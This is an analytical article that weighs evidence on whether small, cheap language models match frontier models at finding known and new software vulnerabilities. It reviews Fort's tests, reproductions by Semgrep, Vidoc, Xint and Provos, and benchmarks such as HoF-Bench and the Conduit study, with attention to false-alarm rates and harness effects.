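Fort published the full transcripts, so anyone can check the grades, but his post doesn't include a marking scheme. In his notes, he describes the final failure as only "implicit" in the A+ answer, so another marker might have given it a slightly lower grade.

A hint may also have helped. Fort says his prompts often contained hints, and gives the example "consider wraparound behavior". Wraparound happens when a calculation exceeds the largest number the computer can store in the space available, and the result jumps to the other end of the range. It is the hardest part of the OpenBSD flaw. If this hint was in the OpenBSD prompt, as seems likely, GPT-OSS-120b didn't have to think of wraparound, but it did have to work out the consequences. That would still be an achievement, since most of the other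 models failed to do it.

The biggest gap in both tests is that Fort didn't run a frontier model on either flaw. We know that some small models can explain the flaws, but not how much more reliably a frontier model would have done so from the same prompts. Frontier models can fail here too. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that, in a different set-up, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it every time.

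In a later forum comment, Fort wrote that Mythos is clearly not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models. His tests can't support this, because they didn't include Mythos and the flaws were already known. He also cites a count kept at the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks AISLE above Anthropic in four of eight categories of AI-discovered flaws. But that count compares two companies, each with its own staff, software and choice of targets, so it is weak evidence about the models.

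### The same function after the repair

Soon after Fort published his results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test", ran it himself on 9 April and added the results to his post. He gave each of six models the vulnerable version three times and the repaired version three times.

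All 18 runs on the vulnerable code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. On the repaired code, GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Mistral's Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. The models' most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

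Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 33%. Three of the six models gave the same verdict on both versions in every run, so we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether this function is safe. Their explanations are more informative, because these models named the real flaw in the vulnerable code.

Because most code is safe, a scanner with low specificity produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable. A scanner with the error rates of Fort's 18 runs would report all 100 flaws along with 6,600 false alarms, so about one report in 67 would be real.

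The true figure would probably be better. A newly patched function is an unusually hard case because it differs from the vulnerable version by a single check. Fort also admits that his prompt probably encouraged the models to look for a flaw. But even a much lower rate of false alarms would leave a team with many more false reports than real ones.

Fort says these errors are why the system around the model is essential. That fits his argument, but the argument then depends on a part of the system that he left out of the test. GPT-OSS-120b's results are better evidence for him, because they suggest that a cheap model might also be able to do the checking. But they come from only three runs, and a model that recognised the repaired code 70% of the time would still get all three right about a third of the time.

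### Do small models beat large ones?

Fort's boldest claim comes from his third test, where he reports something close to inverse scaling, in which small, cheap models did better than large, expensive ones. The test uses the short Java program described earlier, in which the user's text goes into a list and never reaches the database. To pass, a model has to see that nobody can currently exploit the program. It is one of thousands in the OWASP benchmark, and Fort thinks large models have almost certainly seen it in training.

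Fort's full table covers 33 models. Six passed every run: GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty failed. Qwen3 32B passed three of four runs, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed one of three. Fort rated four Claude models as partly or borderline correct, and couldn't give GPT-5.4 Pro a clear mark because its reasoning contradicted its answer.

Only one of the six models that passed, GPT-OSS-20b, is small. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion total parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The other three were among their makers' most capable models when they came out. Many small models failed, including all three versions of Claude Haiku, the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Codestral.

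We can check this more systematically by splitting the table into two groups. Of the 15 models that are sold as small or fast, or that have at most about 120 billion parameters, one passed cleanly, compared with five of the other 18. The split is rough because many model sizes are secret, but moving a model or two between groups wouldn't produce inverse scaling.

Comparisons within a family of models are more reliable, because the members have more in common. Opus did better than the cheaper Sonnet in the 4, 4.5 and 4.6 generations of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed three times out of three, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The one clear exception is GPT-OSS, where the 20b version passed and the 120b version failed, though the table seems to record only one run of each.

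Price doesn't predict the result either. GPT-OSS-20b and Opus 4.6 both passed, though *System Over Model* lists their prices as $0.11 and $25 per million output tokens. GPT-OSS-120b, at $0.19, and GPT-5.4 Nano, at $1.25, both failed.

Whether a model was trained to reason, writing out intermediate steps before it answers, fits the results much better. The six models in Fort's table that always work this way (o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two GPT-OSS models) were right in 12 of 15 runs. Eleven models without this training, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the older Claude models, were right in 1 of 19. The one correct run was Kimi K2's, and counting it in this group assumes that Fort used the standard version rather than the later "Thinking" version.

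This makes sense, because writing out the steps helps with following a list through a few changes. But it is a pattern in old results, not an experiment. Reasoning is optional for the remaining 16 models, and Fort's table doesn't show whether he had it switched on. The reasoning models also tend to be newer.

Some models followed the code but still failed. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list and still called the program critical. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that the harmless word "moresafe" comes out of the list, but reported a high risk anyway. Fort considers the code fragile, and a cautious reviewer might flag it. Whether a model passes his test therefore depends partly on how readily it raises an alarm, not only on whether it understands the code.

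Fort's summary is also harsher on Anthropic's models than his own appendix. He says in the summary that every Anthropic model through Opus 4.5 fails, but in the appendix he rates Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as borderline correct and Opus 4 as partly correct, and notes that Opus 4.5 traced the data all the way through. He also gives Qwen3 32B an unqualified tick in the summary, even though it failed one of its four runs. These simplifications don't change the overall result much, but both favour his argument.

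The timing weakens the claim further. Fort, who first ran this test in May 2025, says that Anthropic's newer models now pass but that small open models had the ability first. That may be true if they are compared only with Anthropic's models. However, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every run, and both came out months before GPT-OSS-20b, which was released in August 2025.

### What larger tests of the same kind found

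One program is far too little to establish a trend, but other researchers have used much more of the OWASP benchmark. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses the same list trick as its example of a false alarm. It tested ten models on 1,974 OWASP programs that the conventional scanner CodeQL had flagged, 525 of them wrongly. The models had to pick out the false alarms.

The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of a model's dismissals that were correct) and recall R (the share of the false alarms that it dismissed):

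F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a plain prompt, GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.825 and GPT-OSS-20b scored 0.690, the reverse of Fort's result. Among the open-weight models that can reason before answering, scores rose steadily with total parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | F1, plain prompt | F1, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 billion | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 70 billion | 0.785 | 0.712 |
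| GPT-OSS-120b | 117 billion | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.893 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.895 | 0.791 |

This apparent scaling trend isn't robust. The steady rise disappears with the detailed prompt, which explained how the data moved through the program and what to check. GPT-5, whose size is undisclosed, scored only 0.758 with the plain prompt, below DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120b. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee good results. Their data support this but don't show that smaller models are better.

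Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested models on the whole benchmark of 2,740 programs, 1,325 of them safe. They showed each model the scanners' warnings and asked whether the danger was real. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly upheld the warning on 23% of the safe programs, GPT-5 on 20% and DeepSeek Chat on 11%. Sonnet 4 fails on Fort's single program but judges more than three-quarters of the safe ones correctly. DeepSeek's lower error rate on these programs does support Fort's view that more expensive models don't always have better judgement.

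### How uneven are the models?

Fort calls AI's security ability "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with size, price or generation, and that the best model for one task may be poor at another. This claim is better supported than the claim of inverse scaling. The table shows his results for the eight models he tried on both FreeBSD and OpenBSD, including the number of correct runs where he ran a test more than once.

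| Model | Vulnerable FreeBSD code | Repaired FreeBSD code | OpenBSD grade | Java false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | Failed |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− | Passed |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | Failed | B+ | Failed |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Passed | Not tested | C+ | Failed |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C | Passed |
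| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D | Failed |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |

The repaired FreeBSD function and the Java program both test whether a model can avoid flagging safe code as vulnerable, yet DeepSeek R1 did well on one and GPT-OSS-120b on the other. A single score for "security skill" would hide this difference. Some of the unevenness is probably chance. Qwen3 32B and o4-mini each gave both right and wrong answers to the same Java question, so a ranking based on one run per model would change somewhat if Fort repeated the test.

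Later evidence from the security firm Semgrep, which tested models on flaws that let one user open another user's records, is also mixed. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 39% with a bare prompt, slightly ahead of the best Claude model at 37%. But Semgrep's technology chief said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

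### What Fort left out

Fort acknowledges that he didn't ask the models to search a whole codebase, and that he gave them no tools, no way to run code and no chance to work in a loop. He calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and he doesn't dispute that Mythos Preview is highly capable. He defends his tests by arguing that a well-designed system would narrow the search and give the model a similar piece of code.

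This is the weakest step in his argument. Fort knew which function contained the flaw and could write a prompt to suit it. A real system has to prepare prompts for thousands of functions without knowing which matter or which hint would help. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the right file but left them to find the flaw within it. Kimi K2 missed all six bugs, including the FreeBSD one it had recognised in Fort's test.

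## Does the result hold when a model must search a whole codebase?

A model given one function skips most of an auditor's work. It doesn't have to search the codebase for the flaw. The vulnerable FreeBSD function is about 60 lines long, and when Vidoc Security had a model divide just the file containing it into pieces for review, the function was number 30 of 42. The prompt can also contain a hint, as Fort's did. And the model isn't given the safe code it should leave unflagged, which makes up nearly all of a real codebase.

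### How rare flaws produce mostly false alarms

The missing safe code matters because vulnerable functions are rare. The earlier calculation supposed that one function in 100 was vulnerable, but the share is probably much lower in software that people have tested for decades. If 10 functions out of 100,000 are vulnerable, a scanner that flags all 10 but also flags 67% of the safe functions, as the models did in Fort's runs on the repaired FreeBSD code, will produce about 67,000 false alarms. Only about one report in 6,700 will be real. The 67% figure is pessimistic because repaired code is harder to judge than typical safe code. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one report in 100 would be real. One person would need more than six weeks to check those reports at 15 minutes each.

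The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the reports to be real. A single model doesn't have to reach that rate, because a system can check each report a second time. If the second check lets through 1% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the scanner's, only 10 of the 1,000 would remain. Using the same model for both checks may remove far fewer. Three of Fort's six models flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time, so asking any of them again would have repeated the mistake. A different model is a better check, and running the code to see whether it fails is better still.

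Fort, as quoted in The Decoder, prefers many adequate models that search everywhere to one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. But searching this way also produces a great many reports of flaws, and somebody has to investigate them. In *The Frontier Isn't the Model*, Leano (2026) says the real reports from a noisy model are hard to pick out because the false ones look so similar. Leano works for Theori, the company behind the scanner Xint, and agrees with Fort that the system matters more than the model.

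Findings from frontier models also need checking. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that security vendors got the best results from such models when experienced researchers validated the findings. XBOW, a startup that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses, found Mythos Preview extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits, and said it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

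### How small differences multiply

Vulnerability work has several stages, and a system that fails at one of them usually fails at the whole task. If a system succeeds at each of five stages with probability p, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all five is:

P = p⁵

A system with p = 0.9 finishes the whole task 59% of the time, compared with 8% for a system with p = 0.6. The better system is only 1.5 times as reliable at each stage but more than seven times as reliable over the whole task. A reproduction that tests each stage separately can therefore make two models look fairly close when one would rarely finish the task.

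The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented to show the mechanism, and real stages aren't fully independent. The weaker system can also try again, and ten attempts give it a 55% chance of at least one success, close to the stronger system's chance on a single attempt. Leano similarly argues that ten runs of a cheap model might beat one run of the most expensive. Repeated attempts help only if something can tell the successful attempt from the failures, and if the failures come from bad luck rather than a step the model can't do at all.

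### The same two flaws with less help

In April, the code-scanning firm Semgrep tested five models on Fort's two flaws without his hints (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Semgrep simply asked each model to find the vulnerability in either the whole file or just the function that contained it, and gave each model eight attempts at every version.

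None of the 80 attempts with the whole file was fully correct. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 never mentioned the right function. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned it every time, but made it the main finding only once. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding in two of eight attempts. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after starting with an incorrect finding.

The models did much better when given the function alone. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, though Gemini didn't explain the mechanism. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each gave one complete explanation and explained most of the flaw in their other attempts, while Gemini failed every time. DeepSeek R1 described parts of the flaw but, in at least one attempt, then concluded that the code was safe.

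Semgrep concludes that none of the models can find the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This is too harsh for FreeBSD, since three models recognised that flaw with no hint except the function itself. Semgrep is also too harsh on DeepSeek R1. It says that R1 missed the FreeBSD flaw or gave no answer in all eight attempts, but its detailed results list at least three hits. Semgrep also says that a model can reliably find the flaws when given descriptions as precise as those in AISLE's prompts, but only one of Fort's eight models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw with his help.

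The rerun shows that Fort's results depended heavily on someone choosing the right function. The frontier models also failed when they had to search a file, so the rerun isn't evidence that they are better at searching. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview or Fort's smallest models, so its results don't measure the gap between them.

### Are AISLE's real discoveries better evidence?

Fort has answered this kind of criticism by saying that the proper evidence is AISLE's real discoveries, not his experiments with small models. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that AISLE finds flaws in code after Mythos is "done" with it, even in FreeBSD, and that these flaws receive CVE numbers, the public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. He disclosed his interest as AISLE's founder.

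The FreeBSD record gives him some support. AISLE compared security advisories from around April 2026 and counted three for itself and three for Anthropic, including the famous one, published a few days before the month began. AISLE also reports that its system later found several critical flaws in FreeBSD, one about twenty years old and open to remote attack.

The file-transfer program curl provides another comparison. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a Mythos scan found one vulnerability. Over the previous eight to ten months, scans with AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Fort says that after the developers fixed what Mythos found, AISLE scanned curl again and found six more flaws that received CVE numbers.

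Comparing the one flaw Mythos found with the earlier dozen is unfair, because the other tools had already removed the easiest flaws to find. The six later flaws are more impressive, since AISLE found them in code that Mythos had just searched. But we don't know how many tokens either scan used, or how much AISLE's months of work on curl helped it.

Real discoveries avoid the biggest problem with Fort's experiments, which is that he knew the answers in advance. They are good evidence that AISLE's system can compete with Anthropic's at finding flaws, but they provide little evidence about small models because AISLE doesn't say which model found each flaw.

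### Three fuller reproductions

Others tried to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased without starting from an isolated function. Vidoc used an open-source coding agent. Theori used its commercial scanner, Xint, as Becker and Martin (2026) describe in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*. The security researcher Niels Provos used IronCurtain, his own open-source framework, and reported the results in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*.

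| Team | Models | Starting point | Human help | What the models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidoc | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | The file containing each flaw | Choice of file | FreeBSD and Botan (both models), OpenBSD (Opus only), parts of FFmpeg and wolfSSL |
| Xint | Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 | The part of each program containing the flaw | Choice of part, then manual confirmation | FreeBSD, OpenBSD, FFmpeg, probably Firecracker, and 12 other flaws |
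| Provos | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 | The OpenBSD code, then other codebases | Steering on OpenBSD, some help with later proofs | OpenBSD, and new flaws or significant bugs in four projects |

FFmpeg processes audio and video, Botan and wolfSSL are encryption libraries, and Firecracker runs virtual machines.

Vidoc's results are the easiest to compare with Semgrep's, because the two firms tested some of the same models on the same flaws. When Semgrep gave Opus 4.6 the whole OpenBSD file, the model missed the flaw in all eight runs, but it found the flaw in all three runs with Vidoc's set-up. Vidoc first asked the model to plan how to divide the file, then started a separate agent for each piece and let it look at other files. This supports Fort's argument that a system can narrow the search without anyone knowing the answer. But running an agent for each piece also cost more, and the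 method didn't help GPT-5.4 find the same flaw.

The closest attempt on wolfSSL was only partly right. The model found where a check was missing but misunderstood what the check should have done, and therefore what an attacker could gain. Vidoc Security concludes that public models can already get "much the same results" as Mythos. That is generous, because Opus 4.6 fully reproduced only three of the five cases and GPT-5.4 only two, and nobody tried to reproduce Anthropic's working exploits. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false findings came from the other pieces of each file, so we don't know how much work it would take to check them.

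Xint searched larger areas of code, including OpenBSD's whole networking stack of about 29,000 lines. Becker and Martin say nobody selected functions, wrote prompts for particular flaws or intervened during the scans, but the team still knew which part of each program contained the showcase flaw. The twelve additional flaws are more convincing because the team had no published answer to aim for. Theori's researchers had confirmed them by hand, but the maintainers hadn't finished handling them when the paper came out. The paper's summary also overstates their severity, rating eleven as high and one as medium, whereas the detailed list has nine high and three medium.

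Provos had an unusual advantage on OpenBSD because he had added the flawed code in 1998. His workflow uses one agent to decide what to do next and other agents to study the code, form hypotheses and test them. An early version using Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but couldn't prove it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a live OpenBSD system. He used this experience to improve the workflow, and says it ran the next investigations without manual steering, although he had to help with one of the final proofs.

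In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and produced a test that triggered it. But Provos used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the flaw was. He hasn't named the library because its developers are still working on the fix, so outsiders can't check the result yet.

An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1 used almost three times as many tokens but cost about the same as Sonnet. A smaller distilled version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow at all, although Provos's title refers to "any model". He concedes that the model's quality still limits what the framework can achieve.

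None of these reproductions tests the small models in AISLE's original argument. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best generally available model when the company announced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 was also a flagship, and GLM-5.1 is very large. The results show that slightly older or weaker frontier models can find many of the same flaws if they have a good harness and someone points them at the right area.

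A closer test of small models uses AISLE's own pipeline. A week after his first post, Fort reported that GPT-5.4 Nano had found the FreeBSD flaw with this pipeline for under $100. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat this with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run put that conclusion in doubt. The evidence that small models can find even this one fairly simple flaw among about 50 files is still mixed.

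### Ten cheap models and 95 real flaws

In July 2026, AISLE published a much larger study, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether cheap models could rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The models included five open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion active parameters and five small or fast models from OpenAI and Google.

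For each flaw, the model received one to seven files, with a median total of 911 lines, and one of the files contained the flaw. The model could report up to five findings per pass, and then three rounds of review and a final arbiter tried to remove the weak ones. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the remaining findings with the official description of the flaw. A match had to identify the same piece of code, cause, conditions for attack and consequence. Each model made four passes, with and without a short security briefing that a model had written about the code.

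Over four passes each, GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95, followed by DeepSeek V4 Flash with 62, GPT-OSS-120b with 52 and GPT-OSS-20b with 40. A single pass found about two-thirds as many on average. Mixing models also helped. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of Luna found 65 for $128.

The programming language made a large difference. The table shows the results with the security briefing.

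| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

Simecek and colleagues speculate that the files a model receives usually show where untrusted data enters the JavaScript and PHP applications, while the problem in the C programs often depends on what happened in many other parts of the code. This explanation fits the results from Anthropic's showcase flaws. FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg are all mainly written in C, and even some frontier models failed on the harder cases in those projects.

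This benchmark is much better evidence for cheap models than Fort's first experiment. It uses 95 flaws instead of two, gives no hints about what is wrong and requires a precise answer. However, it supplies the right files, which removes most of the search. AISLE's system had already found these flaws, so the set probably favours the kinds that such systems are good at finding. The CVEs are also public, so some of the models may have been trained on them. Nobody has checked the judge's decisions by hand, and the judge comes from the same OpenAI family as the winning model.

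We can't calculate a false-alarm rate either, because every task contains a flaw and nobody checked whether the other findings were real. The pipeline produced three or four distinct findings for each flaw it rediscovered. Most files in a real codebase contain no serious flaw, so a scanner that reported something in each of them would produce many more findings for each serious flaw.

AISLE again left out frontier models. Luna finds 68% of these flaws, but we don't know whether Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra would find 70% or 95%.

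### Twenty-four models on one undisclosed codebase

In an October 2026 study, Galea Curmi and Wilde used both cheap and expensive models to scan a real program they call Conduit, a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI models. Its source code is public, but its flaws were not public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised descriptions of them.

The DeepSec scanner selected about 150 files, and each model investigated them and then discarded any findings it no longer considered valid. Galea Curmi and Wilde merged duplicate reports, had a model from a different family review the source code, and tried to confirm each flaw with a working test. They did this twice for each of 24 combinations of model and harness and confirmed 265 security flaws in total.

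The table shows a selection of the combinations, in order of the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Harness | Confirmed flaws | Critical or high severity | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | 57.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 105.5 | 60.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | mini-SWE-agent | 96.0 | 49.5 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
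| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.0 | 53.5 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenCode | 93.5 | 45.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 86.5 | 54.0 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 83.0 | 43.5 | 13.9% | $1.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 77.0 | 44.0 | 22.9% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 76.5 | 37.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.5 | 32.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
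| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 65.0 | 37.0 | 20.3% | $1.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | mini-SWE-agent | 21.0 | 11.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | mini-SWE-agent | 11.5 | 9.0 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

Qwen 3.8 has only 27 billion parameters, but it found as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol and about 25% more than Opus 5. Its false-report rate was higher than Sol's but lower than that of most other models, and each flaw cost less than half as much to find. Gemma 4 31B, another small model, found less than a quarter as many flaws as Qwen 3.8, even though it is slightly larger.

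GLM-5.3 found the most flaws over its two runs, but that was only 160 of the 265, or 60.4%. Another 38 flaws, or 14.3%, were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore recommend combining models and repeating scans, as do Simecek and colleagues.

The review also shows that triage can discard real flaws. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review found that 680 of these were correct. Many were duplicates of flaws the same model had reported elsewhere, so fewer than 680 distinct flaws were lost. Across all runs, including ordinary bugs, the models kept 3,979 correct findings and discarded 455.

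The ranking may reflect the harnesses as well as the models. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and most open-weight models in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Qwen 3.8 also called tools differently in each of its two runs. The cost figures mix actual charges with estimates and leave out the shared review. The study doesn't include Mythos Preview, its successors or GPT-6 Astra, so Qwen 3.8 matched some frontier models but wasn't compared with the ones that have the best exploit-building results.

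Conduit also had 265 flaws in about 150 files, or more than one per file, compared with one per 10,000 functions in the base-rate example. When flaws are this common, a scanner that reports a lot will often be right. Qwen 3.8's false-report rate of 8.8% could be much higher on well-tested software like OpenBSD. Some of the flaws may also be less serious than labelled. Galea Curmi and Wilde say that models typically overstate severity, and that maintainers might accept some of the risks or already have protection elsewhere.

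### Why do cheap models keep up here but not at building exploits?

Kimi K2.6 confirmed almost 90% as many flaws in Conduit as GPT-5.5 did. On ExploitBench, however, it never gained control inside the sandbox, while GPT-5.5 did so on 13 of 41 flaws. The harnesses differed, but the contrast is too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

Much of the explanation is probably that a model can miss one flaw in a source-code audit and still find the next, whereas an exploit works only if every step does. A model that is two-thirds as likely as another to spot each flaw will find about two-thirds as many. The same disadvantage at each step of a five-step exploit would leave it with about an eighth of the stronger model's success rate. Conduit's models also didn't have to take their findings further, because the review process produced the confirmation tests, which weren't part of the score.

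The type of code may also matter. Conduit is written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, which was the easiest language for the cheap models in HoF-Bench. The most common flaws in Conduit let users bypass the gateway's rules or make the gateway contact the wrong server. A model can often recognise these flaws by following a request through a few functions. ExploitBench uses a JavaScript engine written mainly in C++, and success depends on controlling exactly what happens in the computer's memory.

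Severity doesn't explain the difference. Qwen 3.8 found 49.5 critical and high-severity flaws per run and Sol found 53.5, so the cheap model wasn't finding only trivial ones. The severity labels are unreliable, though, and a serious flaw can still be easy to see. A lack of information about the code probably didn't hold the frontier models back either, since extra context barely changed GPT-5.5's yield in a separate part of the study.

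If frontier models lead because they are better at completing a chain of steps, they should also have an advantage on flaws that take a long chain of reasoning to detect. The OpenBSD flaw is the best example so far. In Vidoc's runs, Opus 4.6 found it and GPT-5.4 didn't, although both found the simpler FreeBSD flaw. But in Conduit, GPT-5.5 found a third more flaws than Opus 4.6, so a model that is better at finding one subtle flaw in C may not find the most flaws in an ordinary web service.

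## How much does the harness add when the model stays the same?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the model and the harness together. To measure the harness's effect, researchers have to keep the same model and change the software, instructions or information around it. Several teams have done this on security tasks. Their results range from no gain to a rise from 0% to 30%, depending on the model, what they changed and how much more the system spent.

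### Better instructions and a map of the code

After their scan of Conduit, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran a second experiment on the same code with four models. They chose GPT-5.5 as the frontier model, Composer-2.5 as a strong but cheap one, GLM-5.1 as a mid-range open-weight model and Gemma 4 31B as a small one. The only part of the DeepSec process they changed was what each model saw while it investigated the candidate files.

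The minimal prompt, A0, is a few sentences of instructions to review the code for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt, A1, includes instructions to think like an attacker, a severity scale, a table of about 27 kinds of vulnerability, advice on ruling out false alarms and a list of ways in which login checks can fail. The third version adds to A1 a map of the program built by the code scanner CodeQL. The map shows where outside data enters, which functions call each other and where the program does something sensitive, such as contacting another server.

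The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs, and the average cost of a run.

| Model | A0 | A1 | A1 plus map | Cost, A0 | Cost, A1 | Cost, A1 plus map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | $99.70 | $108.20 | $107.30 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | $6.40 | $19.90 | $5.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | $13.30 | $70.80 | $24.10 |
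| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | $0.12 | $0.22 | $0.25 |

Between A0 and the version with the map, Gemma's findings rose by 96%, GLM-5.1's by 38% and Composer's by 20%, while GPT-5.5's didn't change. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that a better harness helps weaker models most. They suggest that weaker models give shallow reviews and stop early, so the map supplies connections these models would miss. A strong model works out the connections anyway, and the map only makes its prompt longer.

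The individual runs make this pattern less certain. GPT-5.5's average was unchanged because it found 10 fewer flaws with the map in the first run and 10 more in the second. GLM-5.1 found 7 fewer in the first run and 30 more in the second. Only Composer and Gemma improved in both runs.

GPT-5.5's result also depends on which tool produced the map. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried five other kinds of added context, including a similar map from a different tool, Trailmark. With that map, GPT-5.5 averaged 91.0 findings and beat its A0 score by 11 in each run, whereas Composer gained only one finding on average. They had named the CodeQL version as their main test in advance, which is good practice because, with six versions, one is likely to look good by chance. Still, it is too early to conclude that frontier models don't benefit from this kind of help. Even the CodeQL map cut GPT-5.5's false-report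 rate from 10.0% to 5.3%, while GLM-5.1's rose from 13.3% to 29.4%.

A1 without the map did better than A1 with it for every model except Gemma. Part of A1's success may come from higher spending. With GLM-5.1, A1 produced 2.3 times as many findings as A0 but cost 5.3 times as much per run. For the same money, someone could have run A0 five times and combined the results. In the first Conduit study, a single run typically found 68% to 91% of what the same model found over two runs, so repeating A0 would have found more flaws, though perhaps not as many as A1.

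The version with the map includes the whole A1 prompt, so it should cost at least as much as A1 alone, but it cost a third as much with GLM-5.1 and a quarter as much with Composer. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the A1 results from their earlier benchmark rather than running A1 again. If conditions differed between the two experiments, that could explain why A1 alone had both a higher cost and a higher yield. The fall from 71.5 to 42.0 is therefore weak evidence that the map harmed GLM-5.1's results.

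Even A0 is far from a bare model, because DeepSec still picks the files and has the model re-check its findings. GPT-5.5 also had the full Codex harness, while GLM-5.1 and Gemma had the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 may have gained less partly because Codex already gave it more help. The experiment measures the value of extra instructions and information, which is only part of what a harness provides.

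For a feature to help, the model also has to use it. In another version of the experiment, the models could query the map themselves. GPT-5.5 did so for every batch of files, but Gemma did for only 3 of 32 batches in each run and often got the command wrong. This limits how far a sophisticated harness can make up for a weak model.

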